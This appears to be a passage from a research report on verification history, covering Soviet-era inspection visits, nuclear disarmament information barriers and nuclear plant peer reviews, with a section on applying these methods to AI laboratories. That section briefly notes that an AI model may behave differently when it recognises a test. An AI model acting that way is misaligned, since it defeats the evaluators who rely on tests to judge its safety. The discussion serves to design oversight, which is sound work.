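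The State Department disagreed and warned against drawing conclusions from a single visit while Moscow was seeking good publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers. The department was right that the radar violated the treaty, and Soviet officials already knew it. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence matters for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had conceded in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. George Washington University has published part of the note in translation.

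The guests had recorded the building accurately but inferred too much from it. The weak concrete suggested that the radar was not built to direct a nuclear battle, but it did not rule out an early-warning radar, which the treaty also forbade at that location. The most important evidence for an early-warning radar was its location. The delegation interpreted the invitation better, taking the unusual access as a sign that the Kremlin might be willing to negotiate the radar's removal in return for American concessions on missile defence. The Soviet government later agreed to dismantle the disputed parts.

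In December 1987 the Soviet Union let official US inspectors examine and photograph two other disputed radars, near Moscow and at Gomel, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In August 1988 the Soviet arms control official Viktor Karpov privately told an American counterpart over lunch that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But the Soviet side still refused to dismantle it when the formal talks broke up, according to Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Construction stopped that October. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" and that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, according to Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

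### Chemical weapons at Shikhany, October 1987

Shevardnadze issued the next invitation in August 1987 at the Geneva talks on banning chemical weapons, where he also accepted the principle of challenge inspections with no right of refusal. In early October, diplomats and experts from about 45 countries, along with journalists, visited the military site at Shikhany on the Volga. Their hosts showed them 19 types of chemical munition, from a hand grenade to missile warheads, described the poisons inside and destroyed a munition in a mobile disposal unit.

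Guests at this demonstration could look at the casings and write down the figures, but they had no independent way to check whether the collection was complete. The hosts left out a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, that Soviet chemists were then developing. The outside world learned of that work in the early 1990s from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had taken part in the programme.

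The visit still helped the negotiators. The Soviet Union had first admitted to having chemical weapons only that year, and experts drafting a ban could now discuss real munitions and how to destroy them. Soviet experts visited the American depot at Tooele, Utah, the following month, and Britain and the Soviet Union exchanged visits to Porton Down and Shikhany in 1988. The talks produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

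### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

By 1988 the two governments were ready to measure nuclear explosions themselves but disagreed about how. The United States wanted instruments at the test site, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic stations. At the Moscow summit that May, they agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment.

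The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the nuclear device. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and electronic equipment measured how fast the intact part shortened. The speed of the shock wave through a known type of rock gave the yield. Soviet specialists took measurements at the Nevada test site on 17 August 1988, and American specialists did so at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests, which seismologists could use to correct for the local rock.

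Each host still chose the place and fired its own device, but the guests had their own equipment next to the explosion, and both governments had agreed beforehand what it should measure. The governments used the experience to write new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and a related one on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both treaties entered into force in December 1990. Of all the openings in these years, this one most clearly led to a binding result, although the governments had decided to negotiate before it took place.

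### A warhead aboard the Slava, July 1989

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, had helped arrange the visits to Semipalatinsk and Krasnoyarsk. In 1989 he invited American scientists to measure a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet warship, because Moscow wanted limits on sea-launched cruise missiles and Washington said nobody could verify such limits. The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried to stop the visit, but Gorbachev overruled it, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

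On 5 July the Americans and a group of Soviet scientists carried radiation detectors onto the cruiser Slava at Yalta. The ship had one nuclear-armed cruise missile on board, in a starboard launcher. An American detector placed on the launcher picked up gamma rays at energies characteristic of plutonium and uranium-235. The experiment showed that guests could detect this warhead at close range. It could not show that the rest of the fleet carried no warheads, or that a well-shielded one would be as easy to find. A detailed reading may also reveal features of a warhead's design, a problem that later researchers tried to solve with information barriers.

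No agreement to inspect ships for warheads followed. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, and neither asked to inspect the other's ships.

NRDC also took a ten-member delegation to a Soviet laser centre in Kazakhstan that July. The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, replied that their hosts had duped them, because a "snapshot" visit covered only part of a much larger military programme, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. The visitors' conclusion about this laser is compatible with Gaffney's claim about the wider programme.

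### The Biopreparat laboratories, January 1991

The most troubling visits followed the defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, who fled to Britain in October 1989 and described a huge secret programme to turn plague and other diseases into weapons. Much of the work took place within Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. The American and British governments therefore pressed Gorbachev's government in private. It denied the programme but eventually agreed to let a joint team of American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, with a return visit to the United States to follow.

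Biopreparat had months to prepare for the visits. Ken Alibek, then its deputy head, helped host them and later defected. He wrote in his memoir that staff hid evidence and rehearsed cover stories, and that the hosts planned to take up as much of the visitors' time as they could with speeches, meals and drink.

At Obolensk, south of Moscow, members of the team saw a heavily built test chamber that was too large to hide. It had marks that looked to them like the result of explosions, as if someone had been testing how a bomb would spread germs. Their hosts blamed careless workmen. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a staff member told the British microbiologist David Kelly that people there were working with smallpox, which international arrangements allowed the Soviet Union to keep only at an institute in Moscow. More senior hosts then denied that this work was happening.

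Laboratories that make vaccines also need fermenters and sealed rooms, so almost everything the team saw could have had an innocent explanation. The team was more struck by the scale of the sites, the evasive answers and how well both fitted Pasechnik's account. It concluded that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Soviet officials kept denying it, and the American and British governments said little in public, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme in 1992. That September the three countries agreed on further visits, but Russia's military laboratories stayed closed and the arrangement gradually lapsed in the mid-1990s.

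The January visits failed completely as an attempt at reassurance. They worked better for gathering information, even though the hosts controlled the sites and had every reason to cheat. But the guests could compare what they saw with a defector's description. Without it, a team given the same tour and the same answers might well have left merely puzzled.

Alibek wrote that the run-down American sites he saw on the return visit in December 1991 convinced him that the United States had given up biological weapons, but that military members of the Soviet delegation still wanted to report the opposite. He left for the United States in 1992.

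### The visits or the politics

Relations improved after several of these openings. The visits may have built trust, or Gorbachev may have changed Soviet policy and the invitations were one result of that change. Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, took something like the second view, insisting that Soviet foreign policy was inseparable from reform at home. Western governments could also see Soviet troops leaving Afghanistan and, by the end of 1989, communist governments falling across Eastern Europe. Compared with those events, a four-hour visit to a radar station can't have done much to build trust.

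Darilek also gave politics most of the credit, arguing that governments negotiated confidence-building measures when relations were already improving, as in the early 1970s and under Gorbachev. In Darilek's view, the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements had little to do with the revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and those revolutions explain the later cuts in armed forces far better than the agreements do. The Stockholm talks fit this pattern. Negotiators spent the first eighteen months arguing about what kind of agreement to seek, and a substantial result came within reach only when Moscow showed in the late summer of 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection, according to the US Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

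Politics doesn't explain everything, however. The Biopreparat visits took place under the same leader, when relations with the West were warmer than at the time of Semipalatinsk or Krasnoyarsk, yet the guests came home alarmed by what they had seen. Negotiators also needed to know how accurately CORRTEX could measure an explosion before they could write workable rules, and good relations could not establish that.

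The two explanations also overlap. In 1986 few people in Washington could tell whether Gorbachev meant what he said, and his letting American scientists work beside a nuclear test site gave them some evidence that he did. But a leader who wanted good publicity could have offered the visits to Krasnoyarsk and Shikhany just as easily. With so few cases, several of them arranged by Velikhov and NRDC, there is no reliable way to tell how much each visit contributed.

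The political explanation is discouraging for the United States and China, since neither government is going through anything like the Soviet reforms. But East–West talks on confidence-building measures continued in the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland, when much other arms control had stalled. Darilek thought that such talks needed only a "modicum of political will" to begin. If so, the two governments would not need to trust each other before starting a modest technical exchange like the one between the seismologists.

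## Showing a secret object without revealing it: managed access and information barriers

The warhead measurement aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava raised a problem that anyone verifying nuclear disarmament faces. The guest needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, or plutonium from one, while the host needs to keep the design secret. Even a host that trusts its guest can't open the container, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

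Governments have developed two partial solutions. Under managed access, the two sides agree on rules that let guests check one point while shrouds, escorts and route limits protect everything else. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret but releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. No treaty has yet put warhead dismantlement under inspection, so nearly all the evidence about these methods comes from exercises and demonstrations.

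### Managed access, step by step

British and Norwegian experts began working on managed access in 2007, in the first project of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They held their fullest exercise in Norway in June 2009, and the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes it in detail.

The two countries swapped roles. Norwegian experts played hosts from Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. This reduced the risk of leaking real secrets and let each team see the problem from the other's side. Torland had announced that it would dismantle its last ten bombs, of a type called Odin, and had invited Luvania to follow one through the process. The imitation bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal used in medicine and industry, instead of plutonium.

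When the inspectors made a familiarisation visit in December 2008, the two sides broadly agreed on what the inspectors could do and how the hosts would control it. They thought they had settled most issues, but they still had to negotiate many details before monitoring could begin, including building plans, photographs and serial numbers. The hosts also had to watch for individually harmless answers that could together reveal sensitive information. The experts suggested that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them.

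Each day began with a briefing in an inspector station, a room in a low-security area where the guests could write reports and use their own computers. Before entering the high-security area, they went through identity checks, handed over their phones and watches, and walked through a metal detector. Inside, escorts kept them to agreed areas, and the hosts had covered sensitive objects with shrouds and marked where guests could not go. The guests wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read before letting any notes out.

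The guests then had to make sure that nobody could hide radioactive material in the dismantlement area or smuggle it out. Host staff swept the area under the guests' supervision, using both gamma and neutron detectors because it is harder to shield material from both than from one. Torland took several days to dismantle the bomb. After each stage it presented a sealed container that it said held the bomb's core, and an information barrier showed a green light if the radiation matched cobalt-60. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held no radioactive material.

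Seals protected the containers and rooms while the guests were away. The hosts supplied the seals, so the guests added glitter in adhesive to each one, forming a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and later switched between old and new photographs on a computer to look for changes. Both sides attested to the record of the inspection. At the end, Luvania wrote a report on how far the evidence supported Torland's declaration, and Torland added its own observations.

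### A helpful host and a difficult one

The inspectors reported high confidence that the object Torland called an Odin bomb had gone through the whole declared process, but they could not confirm that it was a bomb. The green light showed only that the container held cobalt-60. Even a test for plutonium would have shown only which material was inside, and Torland could have put the right material in a container and kept the bomb. The experts called this the initialisation problem. Seals and escorts can help inspectors follow an object, but someone must first establish what the object is. Torland provided redacted documents about the bomb's history and let a few inspectors see its casing, which helped only a little.

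The procedure had practical weaknesses too. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Shrouded tools in the dismantlement area could have hidden a container for smuggling material out. The hosts had too few staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams were nevertheless highly confident that they had met their obligations, and Luvania called Torland's cooperation exemplary.

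Another exercise, in December 2010, suggests that this confidence depended heavily on how the hosts behaved. This time Britain played Torland, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, and Norway provided the inspectors. The planners told the host team to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012). Torland refused to provide maps or to describe how its weapon containers were built. It admitted four inspectors at a time, for up to 75 minutes. The inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up a significant part of the inspectors' time. The inspectors completed their formal tasks but had little confidence in the results, and they could not identify possible routes for diverting material.

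The comparison is imperfect because the 2010 inspectors made a first visit to a storage area, while the 2009 inspectors followed a bomb through dismantlement. But it points to a danger for guests anywhere, which is that a friendly host makes an inspection feel more convincing even when the host is untrustworthy. King's College London later used student exercises to study the difference between trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, and confidence, which is a judgement from evidence. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) warns that either party may mistake one for the other.

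The British and Norwegian experts also doubted that ad hoc visits would be particularly valuable for verification, because a cautious host is likely to restrict its guests heavily. They recommended long discussions beforehand, shared definitions of terms and more than one visit. If an American or Chinese AI laboratory invited the other side's experts, the first visit would probably be ad hoc too.

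### Inside an information barrier

The barrier in the 2009 exercise only had to identify cobalt. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, developed a fuller approach for plutonium in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The two countries had more plutonium than they needed after the Cold War, and the three parties wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that some of it had permanently left the weapons programmes. The barrier had to show whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether it weighed more than an agreed minimum.

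The first two questions can be answered with a gamma-ray detector. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and each gives off gamma rays at particular energies. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, while plutonium that has spent longer in a reactor contains more plutonium-240. The three parties counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

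To find the mass, a second instrument counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, most of which come from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own. The bursts give the mass of plutonium-240, m, and the gamma rays give plutonium-240's share of the total, s. The total mass is then

M = m / s

For example, 231 grams of plutonium-240 at a share of 6.6% means 3.5 kilograms of plutonium in total.

The instruments therefore collect enough data to work out composition and mass, which Russia treats as secret. The barrier keeps these figures inside a shielded enclosure, where a computer compares them with the agreed thresholds. The guest sees only a green or red light for each question.

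Russian scientists at VNIIEF, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built a working version called AVNG and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues reported in *AVNG System Demonstration* that it measured plutonium sources of known mass and composition. The thresholds were a mass of 2 kilograms and a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.1, so the correct lights were as follows.

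| Test source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

AVNG showed the correct lights every time. It also responded correctly to an imitator, a source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The scientists had prepared a fourth plutonium source, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it. Random variation in the readings would probably have made the lights unreliable for that source. The two sides could avoid this problem by setting the mass threshold well below the amount they expect, but the host could then hold back some of the plutonium and still get a green light.

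A yes-or-no answer reveals little by itself, but guests could combine several to estimate an object's mass. If they could choose a new mass threshold for each measurement, each answer could halve the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance. The British and Norwegian device also deletes its data after every reading.

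Even with all three lights green, the container might hold a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that was never part of a warhead. Another approach compares the object with a template based on the reading from a genuine warhead. In a version that R&D World described, the template is the complement of the expected reading, so a genuine warhead cancels it out and leaves only random noise. Someone still has to vouch for the warhead used to make the template, which brings back the initialisation problem. Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories, who worked on the method, pointed out that the host would have to control the template, the detector and the measurement, which makes the result harder for the guest to trust.

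### Who touches the device last

Both sides have to trust an information barrier, for different reasons. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) distinguishes certification from authentication. The host must certify the device by making sure that it can't leak secrets through, say, a hidden transmitter. The guest must authenticate it by making sure that its light reflects what is in the container. The tasks conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. A host that has it overnight could rig the light to stay green, and a guest could add a recorder. The host needs complete confidence because it can't take back a leaked secret, while the guest can settle for somewhat less.

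The Trilateral partners struggled with this conflict. Mayhew (2021) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the United States or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it. The partners agreed to design, build and test the equipment together.

Another remedy is to make several identical copies of the device. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure in which the two sides develop the device jointly and the host certifies every copy. The guest then picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and examine. The host doesn't know in advance how each copy will be used, and the copy the guest takes home has never been exposed to secret information.

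Suppose the guest randomly picks one of six copies to use and another to take home. The host does best to rig three, which gives it a 30% chance (3/6 × 3/5) that the guest will use a rigged copy and take home an unrigged one, but also a 50% chance that the guest will take home a rigged copy. If the guest can take home all five unused copies, the host does best to rig just one, and succeeds one time in six. These figures assume that the guest can recognise a rigged copy. Random selection also does not protect against a flaw in the shared design that neither side has noticed, since every copy would contain it.

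The British and Norwegian teams tried random selection with seals in 2010. The inspectors picked two sets, took one away to test to destruction, and watched over the other in a clear plastic bag. But both sides lost sight of the second set at times before the hosts applied it, so neither could be sure these were still the seals the inspectors had picked.

At Sarov the American observers could not enter the room that held AVNG. They sat in a conference room in an open area, talked to the operators by telephone, and spent each afternoon watching a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. They also asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe in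 *AVNG Authentication Features*.

This was good evidence that the film showed real events, but not that the device gave true results. To check this, the Americans relied on their part in the design and on the system's two modes. In open mode, which worked only with unclassified sources, they could compare the full readings with the lights. In secure mode they saw only the lights. A rigged device might give true results in open mode and false ones in secure mode, so the designers gave the measurements to a separate computer that received no information about which mode was in use.

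The measurements at Sarov involved no secret objects. For the secure test, the operators filled in a groove on an unclassified container so that AVNG would treat it as classified. Thron and colleagues concluded that authentication generally can't provide absolute confidence and has to rely on many layers of partial evidence.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the test at Los Alamos

The Trilateral partners considered having inspectors confirm that objects were warheads, or even watch warheads come off their missiles, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative. They chose the more modest aim of monitoring secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish whether these were warheads or parts of them, which avoided the initialisation problem.

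The draft agreement was stricter than existing voluntary arrangements. In 1993 the United States had put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring, but it could withdraw this material at will. Under the draft agreement, material would stay under monitoring indefinitely, or until it met agreed conditions, such as becoming unusable for any nuclear activity.

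The most impressive test of an information barrier was part of a parallel US-Russian project. The United States was helping to build a store at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 34 tons of plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium would come from dismantled weapons. On 16 August 2000, Russian officials visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and watched an American system measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists six attributes that the system checked: the three from the Trilateral Initiative, plus the plutonium's age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide. The operators first measured two unclassified sources with all the data displayed, then measured the pit with only the indicator lights visible. The lights showed that the pit had the characteristics the Americans had declared,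 and no classified information reached the visitors.

The Los Alamos test showed that a host could let a rival's officials watch it measure one of its most secret objects. The visitors had less reason to trust the result the lights displayed, because the Americans had built the equipment, owned the pit and run the test in their own laboratory.

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to accepting the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement, according to Shea. But the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested in it, and a separate US-Russian deal on disposing of plutonium had drawn away some attention. In September 2002 the three parties announced that they had completed the task. Their joint statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), directed the experts to begin discussing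 further cooperation "without delay" and promised another high-level meeting in a year. Mayhew found that no such three-way talks took place.

Accounts differ on how much technical work remained. The initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. But according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), Shea told a seminar that year that authenticating instruments had been one of the unresolved issues. The parties had also not agreed on what would make removing plutonium irreversible. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, since one unofficial estimate put it at $10 million a year. Mayhew thought that the parties could probably have solved the remaining problems with more time, and that scientists should do such work before politicians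 ask for it, because political interest may run out before the technology is ready.

### Exercises with more countries

The broadest effort since then is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched in 2014. More than 25 countries take part, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants talked through the dismantlement of a warhead and concluded that several countries should be able to monitor the process together without exposing secrets, although tough challenges remained.

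Germany and France then organised a practical test, the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise (NuDiVe), at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich. The first round took place in September 2019 (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck et al., 2020, *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). The Global Partnership, a group of states that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, called it a success, although a team of evaluators identified possible improvements.

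The second round, on 4–8 April 2022, was planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts from a fictional nuclear power. The hosts' imitation warhead contained radioactive barium and californium instead of plutonium, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). As in Norway, the inspectors had to follow the device through a key step of its dismantlement.

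The NuDiVe exercises are better evidence of how inspection procedures work than of how rival states would behave, because there was no real warhead design to steal and the Global Partnership's list of 13 countries represented in 2019 includes neither Russia nor China. The exercises also show that even a small inspection takes a lot of labour. The 2022 round required thousands of working hours from organisers and participants, according to the University of Hamburg.

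IPNDV has also worked on other stages. In 2019, about 30 experts took part in an exercise to measure plutonium at Mol, Belgium, and the research centre there planned a second event for 2023. In June 2022, more than 50 people from 19 countries met in Brussels for a tabletop exercise on transporting and storing warheads, according to NTI (2022).

It may be easier to check that a warhead is absent than that one is present, because an empty container has no warhead design to protect and the host has much less to fear from detailed measurements. The United Nations' disarmament research institute tested this idea at Menzingen, Switzerland, in March 2023, as part of a proposal to store nuclear weapons away from their missiles and aircraft (UNIDIR, 2023). Measurements on an empty container confirmed that it held neither nuclear material nor significant shielding, while measurements on a container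 of depleted uranium detected an anomaly.

### What carries over to AI

Most managed-access measures would work at an AI company. Hosts can cover screens, collect phones, escort guests along an agreed route and read the guests' notes. An inspector station would be as useful to guests near a data centre as near a weapons laboratory. Conversation is harder to control, and an engineer's chance remark about a training method could help a rival more than anything on view.

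Information barriers carry over less easily, because they need something simple and stable to measure. The composition of plutonium changes slowly, and a plutonium weapon can't work without a certain amount of it. The United States has stated publicly that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams, so the designers of the Los Alamos system could use that figure as a threshold without revealing anything new. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent may be the amount of computing used to train it. The two sides could compare that amount with a limit, but it is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities and an even weaker one to its safety.

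There is no agreed threshold for calling a model safe. A model's score on a safety test depends on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to make it fail. A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not it is being tested. Two governments could still agree on a pass mark, but Baker and colleagues warned that a model could meet it and still be unsafe.

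Inspectors can also rely on a warhead being in only one place at a time. If they follow it through dismantlement, there is one fewer warhead. An AI company, however, could delete a model's weights in front of witnesses and keep a copy elsewhere, or show guests one version and switch to another after they left.

Files are easier to check than warheads in one respect. A standard calculation called a cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code, and changing even one number in the file will in practice always change the code. Guests who record the code can later check whether they are dealing with the same file. This is far more reliable than comparing photographs of glitter, and the code does not reveal the weights. But the initialisation problem remains, because the guests would still need evidence, as with the Odin bomb, that the file was the model the company actually used.

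Authentication is also partly easier, because copies of a test program cost almost nothing and the host could give the guests a complete one to examine at home. The host could not give them a copy of the weights, and the guests would still have to trust the computer that ran the test.

The pace of change may be the most serious difference. Nearly thirteen years passed between the start of the Trilateral Initiative and the demonstration at Sarov, but weapons-grade plutonium changed little in that time. A frontier model can be out of date within a year, so host and guest would need procedures they could reuse for each new model.

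## Peer review missions at nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plant operators have much less to hide than nuclear weapons laboratories, and for more than forty years they have invited foreign experts to look for problems at their plants. In a peer review, people who run reactors elsewhere spend two or three weeks watching the host's staff at work. They then tell the managers what to improve, but they cannot fine the plant or close it.

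### Why operators invite critics

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt the reputation of every American nuclear operator, including the careful ones. By December the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and which sends experienced staff to evaluate their plants. The industry hoped to learn from the US Navy, whose reactors had an extraordinary safety record, and INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral, according to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The operators had come to depend on the competence of companies they did not control, a situation Joseph Rees described in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

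The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 affected nuclear plants in other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Italy closed all its plants, although none used the Soviet design. In May 1989, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Chernobyl had shown them that "an event at one plant impacted every plant", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

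This explains why an operator wants its neighbours reviewed, but not fully why it invites reviewers to its own plant. It does so partly because it can hardly ask others to accept reviews that it refuses. Hosts also say they want to learn. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews safety at Temelin NPP* reports that, after the IAEA reviewed Temelín, a Czech plant near the Austrian border, a director of its owner ČEZ called such missions a very good way for a company to check its own work. Many Austrians have opposed Temelín for decades, so a favourable outside opinion presumably also helps ČEZ respond to critics.

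### An OSART mission from request to follow-up

The IAEA started its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982. By May 2022 it had sent 213 missions to 119 plants in 37 countries, according to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*. France had hosted 34 of them, China 13, Russia 12 and the United States nine. The IAEA carries out six to eight missions a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, so the total is now probably about 240 to 250.

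A government requests a mission to a particular plant by letter, 18 to 24 months ahead. About a year before the visit, the IAEA's team leader spends a few days at the plant to agree on its scope. The standard scope for a working plant covers ten areas, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection, emergency preparedness and accident management. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents at least a month before the visit. The host side normally pays.

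Two IAEA officials lead the team, which has up to 16 outside experts. IAEA guidance requires each reviewer to have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, five of them as a supervisor, and bars reviewers from the host country. Up to three observers can come from plants that plan to host a mission, which lets them see beforehand what one involves.

On the first day the team trains together. On the second, the reviewers meet the managers and tour as much of the plant as they can, looking for things to investigate. They then read documents, interview staff and watch people work until the end of the second week, with more than half of the review period spent in the field. Each evening they compare notes. A senior member of the plant's staff sits in on these meetings and finds the right person to answer when the team has misunderstood something. This makes errors less likely, but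 it also means the reviewers discuss the plant in front of one of its senior staff.

The team writes up its findings in the third week and sorts them into three categories. A recommendation is an improvement the plant should make to meet the IAEA's safety standards. A suggestion is a way to do better still, and a good practice is something other plants could copy. The reviewers must cite a particular requirement in the standards for every recommendation and suggestion, so a host can dispute a finding by pointing to the text. The team does not give the plant an overall grade.

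In November 2026 a team that included Chinese and American experts finished a 16-day mission at unit 2 of South Korea's Shin Kori plant, part of the site that hosted the first OSART mission in 1983. *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the team praised a virtual system that lets field workers and control-room operators train together. The team also said the plant should improve its industrial safety and do more to stop radioactive contamination from spreading.

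The plant and the national regulator can comment on the report before the IAEA finishes it. For 90 days, only the IAEA, the operator and the regulator may see it. The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains that the restriction then lapses unless the host country asks to keep it. A host can therefore keep the report secret, but anyone who knows the mission took place can notice that the report is missing.

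About 18 months after the mission, a few members of the team return to check on each finding. They call an issue resolved only if the plant has dealt with the root cause, not just the examples the team found. Otherwise they judge progress satisfactory or insufficient. In 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, teams rated more than 97% of issues as resolved or progressing satisfactorily.

The choice of reviewers affects who will find a mission reassuring. In January 2025 the IAEA reviewed Russia's Novovoronezh plant with seven outside experts from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, according to Energy Market Price's *The IAEA observes a dedication to safety at the Novovoronezh facility* (2025). However competent these experts were, a sceptical government in Warsaw or Berlin would probably have preferred a team that included some of its own. In remarks published by the IAEA,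 the plant's director thanked the experts for "a comprehensive inspection", although the agency's guidance says that an OSART mission is not a regulatory inspection.

A safety review also covers only safety. When Iran hosted a mission at its Bushehr power reactor in 2018, other governments were mainly worried about Iran's uranium enrichment. The team could judge how well Iran ran the reactor, but checking for weapons work was the job of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, who operate under binding agreements.

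### WANO's confidential reviews

WANO has about 130 members, which own or operate some 460 reactors. Its reviewers come mostly from other members' plants and do much the same work as an OSART team, but WANO keeps its reports confidential.

| | OSART | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The host country's government | The operator, as a WANO member |
| Reviewers | Experts from other countries, led by IAEA staff | Mostly staff of other members' plants |
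| Yardstick | Published IAEA safety standards | WANO's own standards of excellence |
| Frequency | On request | About every four years |
| Follow-up | After about 18 months | After about two years |
| Report | Open after 90 days unless the host country objects | Confidential |

Because peer review reports are confidential, pressure on a company has to come from inside the industry rather than from the press. INPO applies this pressure most explicitly. Each year it privately gathers the chief executives of American nuclear companies and shows them a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. WANO also reviews company headquarters to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants, according to its *Peer review*.

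Peer pressure works better when a regulator has the power to close a plant. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had privately criticised the plant for years, with little effect. Early in 1988 INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO could not have closed the plant itself, and its criticism seems to have had much more effect after the regulator did so.

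Secrecy encourages candour. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that people skip a procedure if journalists and lawyers won't find out, and a reviewer can be blunt with a colleague who may review the reviewer's own plant next year. Secrecy also makes it much easier for INPO to score each site from one to four. The OSART programme publishes most of its findings but doesn't score plants.

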